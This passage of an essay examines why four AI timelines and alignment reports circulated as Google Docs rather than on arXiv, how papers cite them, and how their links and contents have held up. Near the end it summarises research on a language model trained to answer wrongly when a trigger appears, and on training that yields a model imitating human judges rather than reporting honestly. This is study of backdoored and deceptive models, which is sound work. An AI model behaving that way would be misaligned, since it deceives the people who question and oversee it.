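Cotra and Carlsmith both asked for feedback and warned that their conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's. Carlsmith called his views "rough, unstable". Davidson also released a draft whose probabilities were still changing. ARC considered its report published and wanted readers to work on the problem, but gave no similar reason for using Google Docs.

The public could view but not comment on the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith, and even invited reviewers did not write in the margins of Carlsmith's original, so feedback seems a weak reason for using Google Docs. Leopold Aschenbrenner's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), begins with Open Philanthropy's instructions to answer a list of questions and email the answers to the foundation, which would pass them to Carlsmith to help "improve the next version of the report". Reviewers who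 also wanted to comment on the text were to make a copy, put their name on it and share it. This is easier with a Google Doc than with a PDF, but reviewers could have answered the questions just as well after reading a paper on arXiv.

Cotra had warned that her estimates were in flux, and they did change. In January 2021, four months after the release, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, in which she gave a median of 2055 instead of 2050. She also said her estimate of when hardware progress would run out was "not very thoroughly done". Computing had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in about 70 years, so she had assumed half as many over the next 80.

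An author whose numbers are still rough can post a preprint on arXiv and replace it when the numbers improve, but arXiv keeps the first version permanently. Cotra was already worried about people sharing her graphs without the caveats, so she may well have disliked the idea of a permanent copy, though she never said so.

The point about institutional views explains why the reports were not on the foundation's website, where readers might have taken them for official positions. But it is a weak reason to avoid arXiv, where papers appear under their authors' names. When Carlsmith posted his report there, he listed Open Philanthropy as his affiliation, and the abstract still presented "what I see as the core argument" for concern.

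The remaining explanation is that Cotra had other priorities, which she mentioned when a reader asked about a more official release. In an interview with Filan published in May 2021, she said she was trying to describe research projects on AI safety in enough detail that hundreds of people could work on them. She had also spent about a third of her time for six months on how Open Philanthropy hired, promoted and paid its staff. Writing the report had helped with the research projects, because she had learned a lot about machine learning and got to know people in the field. But she did not think its content had been "all that valuable" for them, so she was unlikely to spend weeks reformatting it.

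This is the most convincing of the stated reasons, but it explains why she never posted the biological anchors report to arXiv later. It explains less about why she first chose Google Docs in September 2020.

### A report with no standard shape

Cotra came closest to discussing the choice of format when 80,000 Hours asked what was hard about writing big reports. She said that established academic fields teach new members what counts as a publishable unit of work. Her kind of research had no such standard, so it was hard to know when she was done. She had expected to do a fairly simple evaluation of arguments made by the foundation's technical advisers, but the project kept growing.

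She had an internal draft by November 2019. In January 2020 she began turning it into a version for publication, with a deadline of 9 March, and spent about the first six weeks worrying about how to frame the model. The original question was how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, but she realised that this has no single answer, because better algorithms lower the amount every year. The published model therefore estimates how much would be needed with 2020 algorithms and then adjusts for later progress.

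She also caught herself doing what she called "defensive writing". Knowing that "fancy ML people" (machine learning researchers) would read the report, she wrote ten reasonable pages introducing machine learning theory, although the result depended much more on the effective horizon length, which was messy and not covered in any textbook. For the same reason, she was tempted to write at length about hardware, a subject on which she could say things "that didn't sound stupid".

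In a paper for machine learning researchers, the textbook material would probably have looked normal and the guesses about horizon length out of place, even though the guesses mattered more. Cotra eventually told herself that her job was to set out the arguments and build a model that made sense, and that the next person could put in their own numbers. A folder with a spreadsheet and a working notebook suits that aim. She was talking about how to write the report and did not mention arXiv, so the connection to her choice of format is an inference.

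The interview also makes it harder to explain the choice of Google Docs by saying that the authors' readers were already on the forums. Cotra's release post asks for feedback "from this community", meaning LessWrong, but she clearly also had machine learning researchers in mind, many of whom read arXiv and not LessWrong.

The remaining explanations are practical. The authors could release a Google Doc by changing a setting and copying a link. To produce a conventional paper, they would have had to turn hyperlinks into references, rebuild the diagrams and, in Cotra's and Davidson's cases, decide what to do with several linked documents. ARC's report relies heavily on diagrams, and all four reports have links between sections. This work can be done for a PDF, but it takes time, and people disagree about how much.

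### The case for arXiv

In a post from 25 August 2022 called "Your posts should be on arXiv", Jan Brauner (JanB on LessWrong) argued that a good deal of alignment research on the forums could easily be on arXiv. He gave three of the four reports as examples; Davidson's was not out yet. Carlsmith's was on arXiv, but had been put there more than a year late. Cotra's was "not on arXiv but should be". Brauner had not read ARC's, but thought from its name that it should maybe be there too.

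Brauner thought the main benefit of posting to arXiv was more readers. A paper there shows up in academic searches and in newsletters about new papers, and it can collect visible citations. Researchers who see that others have cited a paper are more likely to read and cite it, so a small early advantage can grow. Two smaller benefits were that arXiv clearly establishes who had an idea first, and that citing arXiv makes a machine learning paper or Wikipedia article look more credible than citing a forum does.

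Brauner thought publishing at a conference would benefit an author more, but it takes far more work. Submitting to arXiv could be as easy as making a PDF and, if everything went well, would take less than an hour.

David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, supported this in the comments. Submitting usually took him under 15 minutes, and he had never had trouble with the moderators. But he had never posted in the computer science section, and the 15 minutes did not include writing or formatting the paper. He advised newcomers to write in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians and computer scientists use, and to list a paper under as few subjects as possible, because the moderators of every listed subject will look at it.

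First-time authors may also need an endorsement from someone who has already posted in the subject, though an academic email address is often enough. Brauner and Holmes both offered to help people find an endorser. This requirement is unlikely to have kept any of the four reports off arXiv. Cotra told Filan that a network of AI researchers was "super important" for her work, and any of them who had posted in the right section could have endorsed her.

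### How long it took people who tried

The comments under Brauner's post are more informative than the post itself because several people reported what they had spent and whether arXiv accepted the result.

| Work | What the conversion took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post on why people work on the theory of AI agents | 89 hours logged by the author, plus 20 to 60 by David Manheim | Accepted |
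| Forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim for it | About 100 hours, including new material | Accepted |
| Final report of a project modelling AI risk | A few dozen hours of paid editing | Accepted |
| Neel Nanda's forum post on grokking, printed to PDF | Almost nothing | Rejected as a "blog post" |
| The same post in LaTeX | About $200, paid to somebody else | Rejected without explanation |
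| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, as a PDF | Hired help to write conversion scripts | Rejected without explanation |

The 89 hours are weaker evidence against Brauner's estimate than they seem. The original post probably took less than 20 hours to write, and much of the conversion time went into adding text, proper figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements. He didn't think the same of changing the style and fixing LaTeX margins. Carlsmith's report already had its full argument and nearly two hundred footnotes, so it needed less new writing, though he still had help with the formatting and bibliography.

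The project report is good evidence that diagrams need not be an obstacle. Manheim, who worked on all three accepted papers, said that nobody had converted the report to LaTeX and that its diagrams were screenshots. ARC could presumably have used screenshots for its pictures of the vault too.

Nanda's experience is harder to dismiss. arXiv rejected his analysis of grokking, which happens when a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The analysis was solid experimental work, and one commenter pointed out that the forum post was already laid out much like a paper, with an introduction and a list of contributions. An arXiv moderator also apparently liked the research. Most people blamed the formatting of the first submission, but arXiv then rejected the LaTeX version as well. Nanda concluded that putting posts on arXiv took more effort than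 Brauner had described, though it might still be worth doing.

Brauner evidently changed the post after the first rejection. It now says that submission can "sometimes" be this easy, a qualifier missing from the earlier wording preserved in Nanda's comment. It also warns that a post that does not look like a research article may need reformatting and may still be rejected. When someone later quoted the under-an-hour claim against the post, Brauner complained that the quotation left out this warning, and defended the claim for posts that "basically look like papers". Brauner thought such posts were not especially rare among forum posts that belonged on arXiv at all.

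That defence seems fair, but of the four reports it applies only to Carlsmith's, which is a single document with numbered sections and a conventional argument. Cotra's and Davidson's each have several parts. ARC's is in one piece, but it tells a story about a diamond and includes an imaginary AI called Cakey. Byrnes suspected that arXiv had rejected his series because of its single-column layout, its casual tone and funny pictures, or its odd mix of disciplines. ARC's report would have had some of the same problems.

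### Whether the work was substantial enough

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who had put a lot of safety research on arXiv, strongly favoured posting the forums' best work there but wanted authors to be selective. As a rule of thumb, he thought a blog post that took less than 300 hours to create should probably stay off arXiv. He said moderators had told some professors that they would probably reject papers of the quality of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and he didn't want the alignment community to annoy the moderators.

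Some of Manheim's examples don't meet this rule. The paper on the theory of AI agents took about 150 hours, by his estimate, and the post on Goodhart's law took well under 300 hours of direct work, though it drew on a lot of earlier thinking. That paper was cited seven times in its first year and 50 more since. So the rule is stricter than arXiv has been in practice. Cotra's report would have met it easily, since she worked on it for more than a year.

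Hendrycks's advice about format was harder to apply to the four reports. He recommended the standard layout of the big machine learning conferences and doubted that an automatic export from a blog would be good enough. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool that turned forum posts into academic-looking PDFs and offered to complete it. Several people were enthusiastic, but the tool would not have helped with a report in Google Docs, because the forum post for such a report contains little more than a link.

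Another commenter was much more critical of arXiv, saying that its moderators took weeks, gave no reasons, allowed no appeal and especially disliked independent researchers without a PhD, so it was easier to publish in a second-tier journal. Manheim had never experienced this. arXiv had accepted every paper he posted without an affiliation, including one he now considered "poorly researched garbage". A few cases that people chose to share can't establish how likely arXiv was to reject any of the four reports in 2022, but it did accept Carlsmith's.

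### Objections to bothering at all

One reader doubted that arXiv was good for anything except status, because people searching for an AI safety topic would find the forum version first, and a PDF is harder to browse and search than a web page.

The first half of this is true for people who already know the field's vocabulary and websites. A former research consultant replied from an outsider's perspective, having prepared evidence summaries for decision makers in government and industry that almost always left out anything not in the academic databases. Another commenter thought the same gap explained why AI safety research was so disconnected from the rest of machine learning. A third liked the idea of sending colleagues a paper without also telling them that its author belonged to a "somewhat weird group".

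The complaint about PDFs is reasonable for ordinary forum posts, which people can read on the page, but weaker for the four reports, because readers already had to leave the forum to open a long document. An author can also use both formats. Carlsmith's Google Doc is still online, as are his arXiv paper, an audio version and a video.

Other readers worried about the attention a report might draw. One noted that some authors keep their reports quiet to avoid speeding up AI development. He also found ARC's report "a bit rambly" and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years. Another commenter accepted that some information is dangerous to spread but considered the risk negligible here. That seems right for these four reports, since anyone could open them and their authors had announced them on public websites.

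Some commenters suggested doing the work for the authors. Somebody could pick out the best posts, convert them, and ask for permission to submit them, and one person offered to help organise and pay for this. Holmes was unsure that arXiv would like a single account posting papers by many people. Open Philanthropy could easily afford conversion, since it expected to give away billions of dollars and Nanda was paying $200. But Cotra or Davidson would still have had to check the result and decide that a draft was ready to be permanent, and their attention was scarce.

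### arXiv's stricter rule of 2025

Brauner's advice is now harder to follow. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys other people's research, and a position paper argues for a view. Authors must include proof of the peer review when they submit.

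Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, a page by the library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. arXiv described the change as firmer enforcement of existing rules, needed because language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write, and computer science was receiving more of them than any other field. arXiv wrote in its announcement, quoted by 404 Media, that many of the reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reported that arXiv may extend the rule to other subjects if they have the same trouble.

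The rule applies to new submissions, so Carlsmith's paper can stay on arXiv. If he submitted it today, it would be the most likely of the four to be rejected. A moderator could easily call it a position paper, because it examines an existing argument, reaches a personal probability and has no experiments or new data. The essay in the Oxford book might not help him, because the rule requires a journal or conference, and the essay is much shorter than the paper. Hendrycks had advised people to put conceptual work in arXiv's "Computers and Society" section, but that section is part of computer science, so the rule covers it too.

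Cotra's and Davidson's reports have a better claim to be original research, because both contain quantitative models that produce new estimates, and readers can run the code. A moderator who looked mainly at the third part of Cotra's report, which discusses at length what we can learn about AI from evolution and the human brain, might disagree. Much of Davidson's model concerns investment, automation and growth, so he could also try arXiv's economics section, which the 2025 rule does not cover.

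ARC's report is the hardest to classify. It proposes specific training methods and shows specific ways they could fail, so it does more than state a position. But it has no experiments or theorems, and many of its pages argue that the problem is worth working on. Someone classifying it might decide from its tone alone, without applying the rule.

### Other places to put a fixed copy

An author who mainly wants a dated copy doesn't need arXiv. After arXiv rejected his long, informal series, Byrnes put the PDF on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free service where researchers store and share their work, and reported that it "seems fine". Since OSF took his series, it would probably take any of the four reports. One of Brauner's commenters recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy archive with milder moderation, which would suit Carlsmith's report best.

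Universities offer a similar service to their staff. Stanford Libraries responded to the 2025 rule by inviting Stanford computer scientists to put their reviews and position papers in its repository, which gives each one a DOI immediately. Staff at a foundation or a small nonprofit usually have no such library.

Posting to these repositories could give three of the four reports the fixed version they lack, with little more work than exporting a PDF. But it would reach fewer of the readers Brauner cared about, because far fewer machine learning researchers look for new papers on OSF than on arXiv.

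## How other papers cite the reports

Researchers can cite the arXiv version of Carlsmith's report. The other three reports have no fixed version, so anyone citing one has to choose a title, a document type and a web address. Researchers have chosen differently, even for the same report.

### Nine references in seven papers

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses Carlsmith's argument and cites the arXiv paper. The same reference list includes a Google spreadsheet and an EA Forum post, so Hadshar was not avoiding informal sources.

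Three papers cite Cotra's draft. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as earlier work on forecasting and links to the release post on the Alignment Forum. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which presents Epoch AI's economic model of automation, cites the draft without a URL. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts for decision makers, links to the release post on LessWrong.

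*GATE*, the 2026 review and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cite Davidson's report. *Efficiency vs Capability* models whether AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) links to ARC's Google Doc. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) cites the same report without a URL and lists the report's authors in a different order.

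| Citing paper | Report | Title given | Date and type given | Where the address leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Carlsmith | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2022 | Fixed version on arXiv |
| Kwa and colleagues | Cotra | *Draft report on AI timelines* | 2020, technical report | Release post |
| Erdil and colleagues | Cotra | *Draft report on AI timelines* | 2020, technical report | No address |
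| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Cotra | *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* | July 2020 | Release post |
| Erdil and colleagues | Davidson | *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* | 2023, technical report | No address |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Davidson | *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | 27 June 2023 | Foundation's web page |
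| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Davidson | *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* | 2023, technical report | No address |
| Friedl and colleagues | ARC | *Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you* | 2021 | Google Doc |
| Nyoma | ARC | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | 2021, technical report | No address |

Only one of the nine references links directly to a shared document, and four give no web address. Seven papers are too few to show how common each way of citing the reports is, and they are not a random sample. Six date from 2025 or 2026, so they provide almost no evidence of how researchers cited the reports when the reports were new.

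*Efficiency vs Capability* also leaves out the web addresses of two 2025 reports from Forethought, so its missing addresses may be due to how its author writes references rather than to Google Docs. In *GATE*, the format does seem to have mattered. Its reference list gives a full web address for Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, which Open Philanthropy had put on its website, but none for the draft Cotra wrote at the same foundation that year.

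The label "technical report" appears in five of the nine references, but *Efficiency vs Capability* also uses it for arXiv preprints. Kwa and colleagues call Cotra's work both a draft report and a technical report in the same entry. A reader would not guess from any of these labels that the authors could still edit the text.

### Which text the authors had read

The 2026 review's reference to Cotra gives the report's title, with "TAI" spelled out, and the date at the top of the document, July 2020, but it links to a September post with a different title. Anyone following the link has to work out that the post is an announcement and click again to reach the folder.

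Erdil and colleagues more usefully recorded that they accessed both reports on 8 May 2023. This was seven weeks before the foundation published its web version of Davidson's summary, so they must have used the draft. Their title for the summary also has "AI" before "takeoff speeds", which matches the release post but not the web page. But the access date only helps readers if somebody saved a copy of the Google Docs at the time. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives only the year, which fits both the January draft and the June page.

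Hadshar's reference to Carlsmith has a milder form of the same problem. Its arXiv address has no version number, so it now leads to version 2, which is newer than Hadshar's paper. A reader can tell from the dates that Hadshar used version 1, and can still open that version.

Knowing which version a paper cites matters most when the paper says something is missing from a report. Friedl and colleagues observe that "latent" could mean hidden from the AI or hidden from the people questioning it, and that Christiano, Cotra and Xu "do not specify which agent's latents they mean". If ARC later added a clarifying sentence to the Google Doc, this criticism would look like a careless reading, and Friedl and colleagues would have trouble proving that the sentence was missing when they read the report.

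Readers comparing two papers may also suspect that a draft was edited between citations when it wasn't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Cotra's median for transformative AI as 2052, while the 2026 review gives it as around 2050. Both cite "Cotra 2020", and both are right, because 2052 was the model's output and 2050 was Cotra's own rounded figure.

The 2026 review also describes Cotra's forecast for transformative AI as one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Davidson's median of 2043 for AGI as one for transformative AI. The format probably hasn't caused these mistakes, since people mix up the terms when citing ordinary papers too, but a direct link to the definition would make them easier to spot.

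The 2026 review defines Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI. Davidson was estimating an earlier period, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The review links to the web page with Davidson's summary, so a reader can spot the difference in a minute or two.

### Finding the passage

Checking a claim against Cotra's report takes longer than checking one against a single PDF, because the report is split across four documents and "page 10" could mean a page in any of them. Its total length is also harder to confirm without a single page count. One writer puts it at 169 pages, while Epoch AI's guide puts it at over 200 "including the appendices". Both could be right if the lower figure leaves out the appendices.

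Rohin Shah's summary and Epoch AI's guide differ on how much weight Cotra gave to two of her anchors. The summary lists 20% for the short-horizon neural network and 15% for the long-horizon one, and the guide reverses these figures. One of them is presumably a mistake. To find out which, a reader has to work out which of the report's four documents contains the weights and then search it. The clickable diagrams in Epoch AI's guide make this easier than most citations do.

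None of the nine references includes a part, section or page number. Machine learning papers rarely include these for any source, and the omission hardly matters when the source is ten pages long. But a reader following a reference to Davidson's report has to search a web page, several Google Docs and an interactive model.

*Efficiency vs Capability* takes a number from Davidson's report. The paper's model depends on how easily AI can stand in for human researchers across different research tasks, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is below 1, the tasks that only humans can do hold back all the others. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the paper compares the values used in three economic models, including 0.67 from Davidson. The reference doesn't indicate where in the report this number appears.

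In this instance it makes little difference. The paper adopts *GATE*'s value of 0.61 and calculates two ratios, both of which must exceed 1 for runaway progress. The ratio for AI's capabilities is proportional to 1/(1 − σ) and comes to 3.45. Davidson's value would raise it to about 4.1:

3.45 × (1 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 4.1

The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07 and does not depend on σ, so efficiency would remain the likelier obstacle. Failing to find the 0.67 would therefore matter very little to a reader, but the reference would have been just as vague if the paper's conclusion had depended on that number.

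Direct quotations are easier to check, since a reader can search a Google Doc for the words. Friedl and colleagues quote ARC's definition of the problem and link to the document, so a reader should be able to find the passage in seconds unless ARC has changed the wording.

### What Google Scholar needs

Many researchers find papers through Google Scholar, an academic search engine that also counts each paper's citations. In January 2023, a LessWrong user proposed that the forums make their posts easier to cite, as MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already did.

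Neel Nanda, whose own work arXiv had rejected, replied that it would be easy to supply a BibTeX entry, a short block of text with the author, title, year and address, which reference software turns into a citation. He said it would be hard to get Google Scholar to index the posts and count citations to them, and he had no idea how to do it. He thought a BibTeX entry would be mildly useful, but much less so without the indexing.

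The essayist Gwern had already solved the hard part of getting a personal website into Google Scholar by adding metadata tags, which search engines read but visitors don't see. The tags give the title, author, publication date and address of the full text, and mark it as free for anyone to read. Gwern had copied them from the websites of another writer, Michael Nielsen, whose pages appeared in Scholar, and was not sure which were necessary. Scholar had no trouble crawling Gwern's pages, presumably because it relies on Google's ordinary search engine for that.

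A Google Doc's author can put a BibTeX entry, or just a preferred citation, on the first page. But the author can't add Gwern's tags, because they go in the code of the web page that displays the document, and the author controls only the document's text. A document shared only by link is also not meant to turn up in a web search.

The tags would not have solved everything, since Gwern still had to check Google Scholar's results from time to time and merge citations that it had attributed to different works. Cotra's report is especially prone to this problem because papers cite it under two titles that share almost no words. If Scholar treats them as two works, each will show fewer citations than the report has. Brauner had argued that visible citations attract more readers, so a split count could also mean fewer people read the report.

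In a later discussion, another forum user called a citation tool "trivially easy" to build and said that policy reports neglected forum research partly because there wasn't one. A maintainer of the site's code offered to review and accept such a tool if anyone wrote it. The maintainer was unsure whether it needed to issue DOIs, but another participant thought a title, a link and the authors' names would be enough. Names were a problem because many people post under usernames, so someone suggested telling authors that they were more likely to be cited if they used their real names.

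There was also some doubt whether Google Scholar should index every post or only those the site's editors had picked. The answer was that indexing a post nobody cited would harm no one, and that Scholar already had to handle hundreds of millions of items.

For the four reports, a forum citation tool would generate a reference to the release post, not to the report. Someone citing Cotra's report would get the title *Draft report on AI timelines* and a link to a four-paragraph post. This is still better than a citation with no link, and if everybody used the tool, the titles would at least match. A preferred citation at the top of each Google Doc would probably have helped more, and would have taken only a few minutes to add.

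### The reports were cited anyway

The former research consultant who commented on Brauner's post had almost always left out unindexed work, but the 2026 review cites such work, including the LessWrong post, Substack newsletters and a post on X. It describes Cotra's framework as the most influential of the models that forecast AI from computing power. But a survey of AI forecasting could hardly leave out informal sources. A consultant searching academic databases for work on automation and economic growth might never have found Davidson's report.

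Other researchers have used the reports' estimates and concepts in their own work. In *GATE*, Erdil and colleagues use Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for AGI. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ARC's distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator to explain a new training method. In this method, a language model learns to answer for evaluators of varying quality, so that users can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one.

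Friedl and colleagues turned the central argument of ARC's report into theorems. They proved that training can produce a human simulator even if the people judging the answers make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make some in other situations and nothing else in the training method favors an honest model. If the judges make mistakes during training, and a model can learn to predict those mistakes, every sufficiently capable model will learn to imitate the judges. The proofs assume that the AI and the people divide the world into the same variables, so they don't cover the mismatch between human and AI concepts that ARC also worried about.

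Nyoma tested for hidden knowledge by comparing two small language models. One learned to answer questions correctly unless a trigger appeared, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answer, the model that had also learned the right one scored more than twice as high on a measure of how complex its internal activity was. Nyoma presents ARC's problem as catching a model that lies, which is narrower than the original problem because ARC's human simulator need not be trying to deceive anyone.

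The meaning of the term has shifted further in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026). The paper introduces eliciting latent knowledge as a field that looks for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth, and credits a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others. Burns and colleagues did develop a method for finding such patterns, so they may be the right people to cite for it. But the passage does not mention that ARC had posed the problem a year earlier, as a question about how to train a model. A conventional paper could plausibly have taken over some of the credit from a Google Doc over time, though one example is not enough to establish this.

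The format did not stop people from citing the reports or building on them, but it is harder to tell whether it reduced the number who did. Some of the citations come from people who would have known about the reports in any form. For example, Epoch AI, which developed *GATE*, had also written the code for Davidson's model. And a collection of papers that cite the reports cannot include researchers who would have found them useful but never came across them.

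## How well the documents have lasted

All four reports still seem to be online. Carlsmith's Google Doc still opens, and there are readable copies of ARC's report from May 2026, and of Part 3 of Cotra's report and Part 1 of Davidson's from October 2025. Cotra's documents had been public for just over five years by then.

The saved copies are in worse condition than the originals. A July 2024 capture of Davidson's *Part 0* is about 60 words long. It contains the title, some menu names and Google's message that "JavaScript isn't enabled in your browser, so this file can't be opened", but none of the report's text. The capture suggests that the document was still public, because Google normally asks visitors to sign in or request access when a file is private.

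The May 2026 copy of the report by Christiano and colleagues has the text without the pictures. One sentence refers to "the colored part of the space" in a missing diagram. A table meant to compare three scenarios repeats the question about the diamond three times, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "No", but without the pictures a reader can't tell which scenario each answer belongs to. The links between sections are also missing, leaving only the word "more" in brackets after each item in the introduction's outline.

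The copy also loses superscripts, which is harder to notice than missing pictures. It turns 2 to the power of 1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits, into "21000000", which looks like 21 million, and it turns 10⁹ into "109". The same fault in a copy of Cotra's report would garble most of the important numbers, which are powers of ten.

### Three addresses for one document

The two copies differ because they came from different addresses. The ordinary address people share opens Google's editor, a program that runs in the reader's browser and displays the document. Software that saves web pages without running such programs gets only the frame around the text.

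Google also changed how the editor displays text. On 11 May 2021, less than two weeks after Carlsmith released his report, Google (2021) announced that Docs would gradually switch from HTML, the usual language of web pages, to a "canvas", an area on which the program draws the letters. Google wanted documents to load faster and look the same on different devices. It warned that some browser extensions might stop working because they relied on the HTML.

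Google Docs has a simplified view for phones, which has a slightly different address and sends the text as a plain web page. The ELK copy came from that view. The exponents probably lost their formatting when somebody converted the page to plain text. A web page uses a formatting code to raise an exponent, and without the code the exponent's digits directly follow the number before it.

The third address exports the document as a file. According to *web_capture/gdocs.rs*, a source file in a tool for saving web pages, the formats include PDF, Word, plain text and a web page with embedded images. In the web page version, Google routes every link through its own redirect service, so the links in a saved copy still depend on Google unless someone removes the redirects.

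| Address | What Google sends | What a simple capture keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | An editor that displays the text | Title and menus |
| Simplified mobile view | A plain web page | The words, but often not figures or exponents |
| Export as PDF | A finished file | Words, figures and layout |

The ordinary address can also give good results if the tool runs a real browser. The text loads in pieces, so by default the web_capture tool waits until nothing new has arrived for a second and a half, up to a limit of 30 seconds. A tool that stopped sooner might save only the beginning of a long report.

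An archived capture that looks empty may still contain the document's text. kmsec-uk's *Google Docs hunting dataset* includes code that extracts this text from the page's HTML. In its example, the code recovers the text, links, creation date and revision number (751) of a document that is no longer online. If the archive that captured *Part 0* kept the full HTML, the missing summaries may be in it.

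The revision numbers could be useful for checking citations. If two captures of a report have different numbers, somebody presumably changed the document between them, and a reader could compare the two texts to see what changed. This would partly make up for Google hiding the version history from the public. The pictures are less likely to survive, because the code recovers only their addresses on Google's servers.

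### How a shared document can fail

The simplest way for a document to become unavailable is for its owner to withdraw public access. Changing the setting from "Anyone with the link" back to "Restricted" takes a few clicks, and every published link to the document stops working for the public. The owner might do this unintentionally. An organisation might tighten its sharing rules for all files, or an employee might remove old permissions without remembering that other people's papers cite one of the documents.

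A document can also disappear when its owner's account is closed. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson wrote their reports as employees of a foundation, and organisations commonly close the accounts of people who leave. An administrator can transfer the files to somebody else first, but has to know that the files matter. If parts of a report belong to different accounts, one part could disappear while the rest remain.

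Unrecorded edits are harder to detect than broken links because the document still opens. The edits found so far in the four reports are mostly harmless, such as ARC's corrected sentence about the direct translator. But without an earlier copy, nobody outside the organisation that published a report could rule out larger ones.

Links between documents are another weak point. One in Davidson's report, for example, leads to the foundation's old address. When Google added tabs to Docs in 2024, it also changed the codes behind table of contents entries, which broke internal links in some converted copies.

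### Google's 2021 change to Drive links

In 2021 Google added a "resource key", an extra code, to the links for some files that people had already shared. Google (2021) explained in June that the change was meant to make sharing more secure. Anyone who had already viewed an affected file could keep using the old link. New readers needed the link with the key or had to ask the owner for access.

Google began notifying owners about the update on 26 July and gave them until 13 September to respond. Most owners could exempt their files, but some had administrators who decided for them. If the owner did nothing, the update generally went ahead. Google finished applying it at the end of September.

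The change did not affect files made in Google Docs, Sheets or Slides. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's notice to staff and students, *Google will update specific Drive-shared links starting September 13*, it affected only files in other formats, such as PDF and Word, that were uploaded in November 2017 or earlier.

Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, the two of the four that were already public, were safe from the update because they were Google Docs and because they were too recent. The update also covered folders, so Cotra's folder could in principle have been at risk, but a folder for a project that began in 2019 is very unlikely to date from 2017. According to a later Google help page, *Manage the link-sharing security update for files*, Docs are still exempt from resource keys.

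The update broke links to PDFs but did not affect Google Docs. An author who exported a report to PDF in 2016 to preserve it, and shared the PDF through Drive, would therefore have been worse off than one who shared the original document. The author might not have noticed, because the link would still have worked for the author and for everyone who had read the report before. Only new readers would have had to request access.

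### Link rot and content drift

Deleting a Google Doc or making it private causes link rot, meaning that its web address no longer leads readers to the document. Editing it causes content drift, meaning that the address still works but readers no longer see what an author cited.

The best-known large study of link rot is probably Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (May 2024). Pew sampled just under a million web pages that had existed between 2013 and 2023, and found that 25% were gone by October 2023. Among pages from 2013, the figure was 38%. Most of the missing pages were on websites that still worked, but for 9% of the sample the whole site had vanished. Google's site is unlikely to vanish soon, so the main danger for a shared document is that it will disappear while the site remains.

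The survival of all four reports is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Google Docs last longer than other pages. About one in five of the pages Pew sampled from 2021 had disappeared within two years. If each report had faced the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of all four surviving two years would have been:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Famous reports also have a better chance than ordinary pages, since a broken link would quickly bring complaints.

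Estimates of content drift depend heavily on what counts as a change. In 2016, Jones and colleagues found that more than 75% of the web references they checked in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since the citation, according to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026). In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tested only whether pages that supported a particular claim in 2023 still supported it in October 2026. Of the pages that still opened and had usable content, 5.8% no longer supported the claim.

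Both results can be right, because most changes to a page don't affect the claim it was cited for. Restoring the missing "we" in ARC's report would count as a change by the first standard but not by the second. Carlsmith's May 2022 note is harder to classify, because the Google Doc still supports a paper that quotes his original 5% but now also gives his higher estimate. Zhang used a language model to judge whether each page supported its claim, and the model could have classified a case like this either way.

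Zhang also showed how easily researchers can mistake a failed download for a changed page. When a simple program requested pages, 20.9% of those returned with the web's success code, 200, lacked their main content. Some were error messages or checks for robots, and others were empty frames that a program still had to fill in, like the capture of *Part 0*. Treating every such response as the real page would have put content drift at 21.9%, nearly four times as high.

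A Google Doc could mislead researchers who measure link rot, too. Pew Research Center counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes. If a report's owner makes it private and visitors get a sign-in page, this kind of check would count the report as available. Zhang found that a few simple tests catch most of these failures. One test flags any page with fewer than 930 characters of text, and it would flag the capture of *Part 0*, which has fewer than 400.

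### Copies made by other people

If one of the reports disappeared, readers would have to rely on copies that other people happened to make. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has an entry for the report by Christiano and colleagues, with the abstract and a PDF that should keep the diagrams the plain text lost. But the entry gives only the report's year, so a reader checking a quotation against the PDF couldn't tell from the entry when the copy was made.

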